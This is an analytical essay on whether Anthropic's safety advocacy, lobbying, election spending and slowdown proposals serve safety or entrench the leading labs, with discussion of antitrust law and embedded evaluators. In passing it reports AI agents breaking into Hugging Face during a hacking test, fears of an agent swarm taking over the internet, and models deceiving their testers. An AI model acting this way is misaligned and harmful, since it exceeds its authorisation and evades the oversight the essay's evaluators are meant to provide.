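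Anthropic's opposition to the ban is ambiguous evidence of its motives, because a company that hoped to burden small rivals with state rules would also want states to remain free to write them. The state rules Anthropic then supported matter more, and one of them, SB 53, exempted small companies from its expensive duties.

Supporters of preemption tried again late in 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the order also instructed Sacks and another adviser to draft federal legislation that would override them.

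When Anthropic announced a political donation in February 2026, it opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). This is compatible with Clark's earlier preference for a single federal standard if that standard is strict. If Anthropic wanted weak rules, it could have accepted preemption on easier terms, such as those OpenAI proposed in 2025.

### Chips and Chinese customers

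Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls well before Amodei's statement of July 2026. On 2 December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the government to keep Nvidia's advanced Blackwell and H200 chips out of China and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. He called these controls the most important way to stop China from closing the gap in AI.

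Chhabra also asked Congress to consider barring companies headquartered in China from using any American frontier model. That September, Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated, and he knew of no competitor that had done the same. A law would have made OpenAI and Google give up those customers too. As in the game between two labs, the lab that has already accepted a cost gains when the law imposes it on the other.

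He was frank about another advantage. He proposed voluntary international standards for "trusted AI", such as testing models before release and publishing the results, and said these would naturally lead to "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied countries. The standards might also improve safety, but Anthropic sells such models, so a critic could cite the testimony as evidence of a commercial motive.

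Anthropic lost part of this argument six days after the hearing, when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lobbying against those sales had also carried some risk for Anthropic, because Nvidia was one of its suppliers and had agreed the month before to invest up to $10 billion in it.

### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023. According to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, while Google spent $3 million and Meta spent $5.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz also registered for the first time that year and spent $120,000.

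Three years later, Anthropic spent $2.11 million in a single quarter and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, but under a different accounting method. Anthropic had already spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about 50% more than OpenAI. Among older companies, Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

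Companies have to disclose the bills they discussed but not what they said about them. Anthropic listed a children's online safety bill, a bill on chip exports and a bill to make data centres bear their own electricity costs. OpenAI's list included cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Exame points out that listing a subject doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed it, and that spending doesn't prove the lobbying worked. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry's lobbying had been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support. Her description matches most of the companies' public requests but not Anthropic's recent ones.

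The amounts are small for these companies. The $5.64 million Anthropic spent over nine months equals about 46 minutes of its revenue, an expense it would hardly notice whether or not it was sincere.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The companies' executives and investors spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026. Much of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and favors light federal rules that displace state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

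Late in 2025, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First Action to oppose it. The nonprofit, which is linked to three super PACs, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and barred the group from using either gift to influence an election. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026), and several employees gave $2.15 million more in one quarter (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*). The restriction on Anthropic's own gifts may achieve little, since money for public education can free other donors'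 money for campaigns.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided in early November | 10 of 17 |
| Primary election of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act | $8 million against him; he lost | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The side that wanted more regulation spent more in these elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The large companies that want less regulation still dominate lobbying. Anthropic's $40 million is not in the campaign totals if the group respected the restriction.

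Leading the Future's record of wins is less impressive than it looks. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs claimed a 92% success rate by backing candidates who were certain to win, while about half of their money went to losers. AI groups also chose safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one of the few exceptions was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed had lost.

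Public First's largest effort, its support for Bores, failed even though it spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. It helped elect Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

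Critics can fairly compare this with Stigler's theory, in which an industry pays politicians for regulation with votes and money. A group that Anthropic funds helped a politician who wrote a law that Anthropic endorsed. Leading the Future did the same thing in reverse when it campaigned against Bores. But the law Wiener wrote binds Anthropic, so it would be odd for the company to spend money to get it unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

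Public First's support for Senator Pete Ricketts is more awkward for Anthropic. Ricketts chaired the hearing at which Chhabra testified, and two days later he introduced a bill to stop the administration from loosening chip controls. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* lists him among the candidates whom Public First's committees supported in 2026. He may have held these views regardless of the money, and as far as anyone knows, Anthropic did not choose the recipients. But his bill would have restricted Chinese rivals at little cost to Anthropic.

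Neither side's money explains most of the results. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Opponents of regulation have a greater advantage in the Senate, where the group's spokesman said AI regulation needs 60 votes. They can block a law with 41 senators, while its supporters must also win the House and the president.

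### The accusers' own interests

Sacks had investments at stake while he accused Anthropic. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said the claim of a conflict of interest was false. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings before he began work, and the ethics office had reviewed his remaining investments. But the December 2025 executive order asked him to help draft a law removing state rules on the kind of company he still partly owned.

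Krishnan, who joined Sacks in criticising Anthropic, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. If capture means control of the regulator, it fits these two men better than it fits Anthropic, because the former officials at Anthropic had left government. This doesn't show that either man changed any policy for money. Both had argued for light regulation before they joined the government.

Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", the startups that cannot afford large legal departments. According to CNA, it also invests in OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival. The firm would therefore gain from weaker rules for both startups and a leading AI company. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the 2026 election cycle, mostly to support Republicans.

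LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models. He had argued for years that such models were a dead end, so the startup followed from his opinions, though he now has a financial stake in them. Nvidia opposes controls on the chips it sells. It argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, which could be true even though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

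### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. An executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the loss would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $300 million would be about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue the next month. The policy also had commercial advantages, because it made it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models on Claude's outputs and pleased members of Congress who wanted a tougher line on China. But Anthropic's competitors could have had the same advantages, and Chhabra said none of them had copied the policy.

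Anthropic lost more in its dispute with the Department of War. Under their agreement, it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, but would not let a private company decide how the military operates. Amodei refused to give way before the department's deadline of 27 February 2026. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

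Anthropic sued in March and told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year because military contractors might have to stop using Claude. The company had a reason to stress its losses in court, and its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $65 billion by the end of July despite the dispute. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a separate order against the company.

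The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will defend some principles even when doing so hurts the company. It is weaker evidence about regulatory capture, because the company was resisting a customer's demands. A company could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still want rules that burden its competitors.

Anthropic faced a different kind of loss in June 2026, when the government used export control law to order it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models, because of cybersecurity concerns. The shutdown was brief, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), and a video on Baeza Garcia's page reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. The order is not evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the company did not choose this loss, but its response provides some evidence. In July, Anthropic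 still repeated that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

A company that supported strict rules only because it expected to escape them would probably have kept quiet after that experience. But a strategic company also had a reason to ask for a law, because one with published tests and deadlines would be easier to plan around than a sudden order, and Anthropic could help design it.

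### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's reputation for caution also has commercial value. In the days after the Pentagon dispute became public, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Download rankings don't measure how many new users stayed, and most of the company's growth probably came from businesses that wanted a good programming tool. Still, a bank choosing between two similar products might prefer the supplier that publishes more about its tests.

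Recruitment may matter more, because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a frontier developer. OpenAI's experience partly supports Amodei's claim that safety practices attract staff. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, many OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million to the group, according to NDTV Profit. AI researchers evidently care enough about their employers' politics to make an executive change his plans, so a company that supports safety laws probably finds it easier to hire and keep them.

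Anthropic has also used its caution as a selling point with the government. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* describes how Clark and Amodei visited Congress in September 2025 to ask for transparency rules and export controls, in the same week that their colleagues promoted Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year. OpenAI and Google offered similar discounts without Anthropic's record of supporting regulation, so the warnings do not seem to have been necessary for the sales. Within six months, Anthropic had lost the federal market, at least for a time, because of its restrictions on the use of Claude.

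Safety advocacy also reaches investors. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just as they needed capital before their stock market listings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that autumn. A reputation for safety could raise the share price if investors feared accidents, lawsuits or sudden government orders. But warnings that the product might cause a catastrophe could also frighten investors away, and nobody has separated these effects from the much larger effect of rapidly rising revenue. Investors may even have learned from the brief suspension of two models in June that safety failures could stop sales overnight.

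The gains also depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. If every company supported safety laws, Anthropic would lose some of the advantage of being known for supporting them. A company that cared only about that reputation would prefer to keep its safety practices voluntary and distinctive, so Anthropic's support for making them compulsory is some evidence that it is sincere.

### Why paying a price shows belief but does not justify a rule

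Economists call a costly action a signal if someone with different intentions would be less likely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is sincere. She guesses that a sincere company would refuse Chinese-owned customers 60% of the time, and a company that only wanted to harm its rivals would do so 20% of the time. When Anthropic refuses them, her estimate that it is sincere rises to

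(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If she then learns that the refusal wins friends in Congress and hinders competitors, she may estimate that the strategic company would refuse 50% of the time. The same calculation now gives about 55%. Anthropic lost the same amount of money in both cases, but its refusal is much weaker evidence when a strategic company would also have found it worthwhile.

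By this standard, the donations and lobbying budgets are almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives, since the company can easily afford them and they could serve either motive. Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence, because a company seeking the administration's favour would probably have accepted them, as OpenAI did. Its support for SB 53 is modest evidence, as the law placed little burden on it. The changes it sought to SB 1047 are slight evidence against its sincerity, unless the bill really was too rigid. On balance, the record makes it more likely that Anthropic believes its warnings. Commercial interest could still shape which remedies the company prefers, and its requests about chips are where that influence is most likely.

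Even if we knew for certain what Anthropic believes, we would not know whether its proposals are good. A company can be willing to lose money for a rule that does not work, or that works but burdens everyone else too much. Chip controls are worth having if they slow hostile governments' development of dangerous systems more than they encourage China to build its own chips. Letting governments block models is worthwhile if officials can identify the dangerous ones and will not use the power to punish companies they dislike. The Pentagon dispute gives some reason to worry about such punishment, and the company that lost the most in it is asking for governments to have this power.

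## Whether a coordinated slowdown and outside evaluators would protect the leading labs

After a federal order shut down two of its models, Anthropic still wanted governments to have the power to block models. That power is part of a plan Amodei set out in two essays in autumn 2026 to slow the whole industry. The plan led critics to accuse the leading companies of wanting to stop competing with one another.

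### What Amodei and Altman proposed

In the first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had improved much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

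He wanted every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company had not promised to slow down by itself.

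On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for an American law. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese news site, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative American site, summarise them in much the same way:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
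- Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
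- An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security standards, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

The last principle would let the agency hold back a model that posed no immediate danger. Amodei preferred it to a cap on computing power but proposed no figures for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. The second point addresses the Townhall column's criticism that his September essay left out liability.

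Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day. As Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises it, they want shared limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before any lab passes each new threshold. For the thresholds they favour a measure called perplexity, which records how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the N words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

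perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity would track ability more closely than the computing thresholds in state laws, which treat efficient and wasteful training runs alike. But OpenAI's published scores are for base models, and much of a model's skill at tasks such as hacking comes from later training. Scores from different companies are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and splits it into tokens the same way.

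### The charge that the labs want a cartel

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that a coordinated slowdown and new rules would protect the leading labs. The labs lose money because each has to keep spending on training or fall behind the others. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. If the labs slow down together, the article argues, each can spend less without losing its place, and the rules will keep out companies that cannot afford to comply. It compares the plan to proposals from Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to hold up prices during the Great Depression.

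It also compares the embedded evaluators to published railway rates. Railways that had agreed on prices used to cheat by giving favoured customers secret rebates, and publishing the rates exposed them. Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's central problem is detecting members who cheat. A lab that had promised to go slowly could train a model in secret, and an evaluator working in its offices might notice. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. But an honest safety agreement needs inspectors as much as a cartel does, so their presence doesn't show whether the labs have made a safety agreement or formed a cartel.

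A coordinated slowdown could save the leading labs money. For example, a lab that spends $10 billion on each generation of models and builds one every eight months spends $15 billion a year. If a shared rule stretched the cycle to nine and a half months, yearly spending would fall to about $12.6 billion. Each model would also stay at the top for longer, giving the lab more time to recover the cost of training it. Ball objects that delay shortens that time, but a shared delay would lengthen it. The gain would disappear if a company outside the agreement caught up, or if the labs spent the savings on computing power.

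In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is the best quotation his critics have. But a sincere proposal would include the same promise, because no company would volunteer for a slowdown that let its competitors overtake it.

Anthropic's defenders can use the game between two labs to explain why a careful company wants a law, but it describes a cartel equally well. If "careful" becomes "sells less at a higher price", both companies still do better by cooperating than by undercutting each other. The two cases differ in their effect on the public, which the payoffs leave out. Some delay in better medicine and software is worth it if the slowdown prevents a disaster, but not if it prevents nothing.

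Trump rejected the plan for nearly the opposite reason. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Altman had anticipated the cartel charge. According to Inc. Russia, he said in a July podcast that the main difficulty was slowing down without letting the largest developers close the market and without appearing to collude.

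### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, without weighing its benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said that anyone who believes competition is bad for a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

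A 1969 antitrust case resembles an agreement among labs to slow development. The Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back competition in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. The labs, unlike the carmakers, say they would be slowing a technology that endangers the public. A court applying the Professional Engineers ruling would give that difference little weight.

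Antitrust law lets competitors lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court settled this in 1961, in a case about railways that campaigned against trucking companies. A waiting period imposed by Congress would therefore need no antitrust exemption, but the agreement among companies in Amodei's September plan probably would. If Congress enacted what the labs wanted, though, the effect on customers might be the same as under a private agreement.

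Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver, for "certain kinds of safety conversations". But PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse but still want the labs to hold safety talks under a different structure.

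The effect of an antitrust exemption would depend mostly on its wording. Labs have good reason to warn one another that a model has learned to deceive its testers, or to share a test for such deception. They can do that without discussing release dates, prices or training budgets. An exemption limited to this kind of safety information would be of little use to a cartel, but it also wouldn't cover the limits on pace that Amodei wants companies to agree on.

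On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The companies will also meet to set standards. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

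The Accord is poor evidence of a cartel because the companies did not promise in it to limit the speed or capability of their models. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, read it as permission for the labs to meet and agree on standards, but it is at most political permission. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute the labs, but the labs' customers could still sue.

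An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and Axios described the subject as AI safety. A safety inquiry would not by itself test the cartel charge, but the FTC also enforces competition law and could pursue that charge too.

### Which companies the proposals would bind

Amodei says his law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Critics point to the draft federal bill that Sacks attacked in October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had been pitching the draft to Congress, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also treats it as Anthropic's. Sacks was therefore right about where it came from. Hot Air repeats the objection that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what today's leading models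 use.

A low computing threshold need not catch small companies if the law also has a financial threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework combined a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a test of revenue or research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the October draft kept the financial test, the law would not cover a startup that adapts an open-weight model, and the complaint would largely fail. Sacks and Hot Air mention only the computing figure.

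The draft is stronger evidence for the critics who fear weak rules. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June summary of its framework, that preemption should be "surgical". Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no law. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on preemption, and six weeks later Amodei wanted a federal law that states could exceed. Either the company changed its mind under criticism, or it asked Congress for less than it asked for in public.

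In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House. It would bind fewer companies and has three tiers. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed private body, would fall only on companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Companies in the middle tier would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the bill's provisions.

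Neither bill includes Amodei's waiting period. A law that covers only companies near the frontier would exempt startups from the wait, but presumably not a developer a few months behind the leader.

### A four-month lead and a 90-day wait

Suppose the leader finishes a model in month 0 and the follower finishes an equally good one in month 4. That is a large gap, since Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With its new model's help, each lab needs eight more months to build the next generation. Without that help it works at half speed, so it does only six weeks' worth of work during a 90-day wait.

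| Rule | Leader finishes next model | Follower finishes next model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Wait binds only the leader | Month 9.5 | Month 12 | 2.5 months |
| Wait binds both | Month 9.5 | Month 13.5 | 4 months |

If the rule binds only the leader, the follower gains six weeks but does not catch up. The wait ends in month 3, before the follower has matched the leader's first model. The lead would vanish only if the agency extended the wait to eight months. If AI did so much of the research that work stopped without it, a 90-day wait would cut the lead to one month.

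If the rule binds both labs, the lead stays at four months, as it would have with no rule. But if the follower was gaining, a shared wait gives the leader more time ahead. Suppose the follower needs only seven months per generation. Without a rule, it catches up after four generations, in month 32. With a shared wait, it still needs four generations, but they last until month 38.

Whether the follower has to wait could depend on how a law defines the frontier. Anthropic's own trial applies to a new model that "advances the frontier". If a law used those words to mean the industry's frontier, a follower that only matched the leader's model would not have to wait, and the lead would shrink. If they meant an advance on the company's own previous model, both labs would have to wait. A leader that wanted protection would lobby for the second meaning. An honest regulator might also favor it, because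 a dangerous model is no safer when another lab has already built one like it.

The follower may also gain an advantage if the leader puts its new model on sale during the wait, because the follower's engineers could use it to write code for their own next model while the leader's engineers could not. Developers usually forbid customers to build competing models with their products, but would struggle to detect violations.

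The capability thresholds could do more to block a follower when it reaches them. Suppose the next generation of models crosses a threshold. The leader trains its model by month 8, needs six months to meet the standard, and can release the model in month 14. The follower trains its own by month 12. If it also needs six months, the lead remains four months. If it can copy safeguards the leader has published and needs only two, the lead disappears. If it has a small safety team and needs ten, the lead doubles. Because sharing its safety methods would shorten its lead, a leader could keep them secret and turn the safety standard into a barrier. A law could make publishing safety methods a condition of passing the threshold, but Amodei's five principles don't include that.

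Chinese developers would not have to wait, and Amodei puts them 6 to 12 months behind the Americans. With a nine-month gap and the same assumptions, an American leader that waited 90 days each time would lose its lead after six generations, or nearly five years. If work stopped completely during each wait, the lead would be gone in under three years. To slow Chinese developers as well, Amodei proposes tightening chip controls and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. These measures make the plan more consistent, but like his earlier requests about chips, they also burden Anthropic's competitors.

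### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Embedded evaluators who are friendly to the leading labs could also protect them. Hot Air says the evaluators are separate from Anthropic legally "but not functionally". Its argument relies heavily on social ties and shared membership of the effective altruism movement, which are weak evidence that a company controls an organisation.

The American Conservative alleges more specifically that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, partly funds METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. The article does not give the size or date of any grant, and it quotes no reply from METR or Anthropic.

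Karnofsky has publicly disclosed the marriage, and he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before joining Anthropic. The article omits a more direct financial link between the foundation and Anthropic. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the company. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and free computing power. These connections are close enough that METR should not be the only judge of Anthropic, but they do not show that Anthropic directs METR's work.

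METR's conduct is better evidence of how independent it is than its connections are. According to Tech Trenches, it worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei made his public commitment. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. That finding is convenient for Anthropic, which is asking for a limit on the speed of AI development. But Mowshowitz writes that METR has also questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low.

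Anthropic had promised that evaluators could publish without its editorial control, and that it would remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings. Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting trade secrets or its reputation. Mowshowitz attributes the limits on evaluators' access at Anthropic and OpenAI to intellectual property concerns. Evaluators who work in several labs could carry one company's plans to another, so a law would also have to forbid that.

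The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, too little to make the whole firm dependent on Anthropic, though the team that earned it would want to keep the contract. The larger problem is that Accenture sells services built on Claude. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Anthropic's June framework called for an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and it's hard to see how Accenture could meet that standard.

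To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic's framework proposes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license assessors under conflict-of-interest rules, and a congressional watchdog would check every year whether there were enough of them. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns that a handful of approved assessors with long queues could shut out a new lab as effectively as a ban. The largest labs could book assessors years ahead, so a shortage would benefit them even if every assessor were honest.

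California legislators considered outside auditors in two bills introduced in 2025. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a law would give developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. Amodei's November principles avoid this problem by leaving companies liable even when they have followed every rule.

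### What Anthropic did alone and what its rivals did

By November Anthropic had gone further than it promised in September. According to Mynavi News, it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It spent the time improving security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and planned to move more than a hundred others. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on more capable ones. If AI help doubles the speed of research, the trial delays Anthropic by about one week per generation.

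Its competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. OpenAI had itself paused part of its training for two weeks in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported, and Altman and Brockman say a further pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

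A company that holds back alone is not behaving like a cartel member, because cartels raise profits when their members hold back together. Losing six weeks is also a real setback if the leaders are only a few months apart. But Anthropic might accept a small loss in the hope of a law that would bind everyone, and it was still selling its existing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

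Tech Trenches also doubts that the delay deserves the attention it received. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its share sale prospectus, in a section on risks to investors that warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the blog accepts that the company postponed something. However, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin training. The embedded evaluators could remove much of this doubt by publishing the training run's start date and a log of what each new model worked on during its 14 days.
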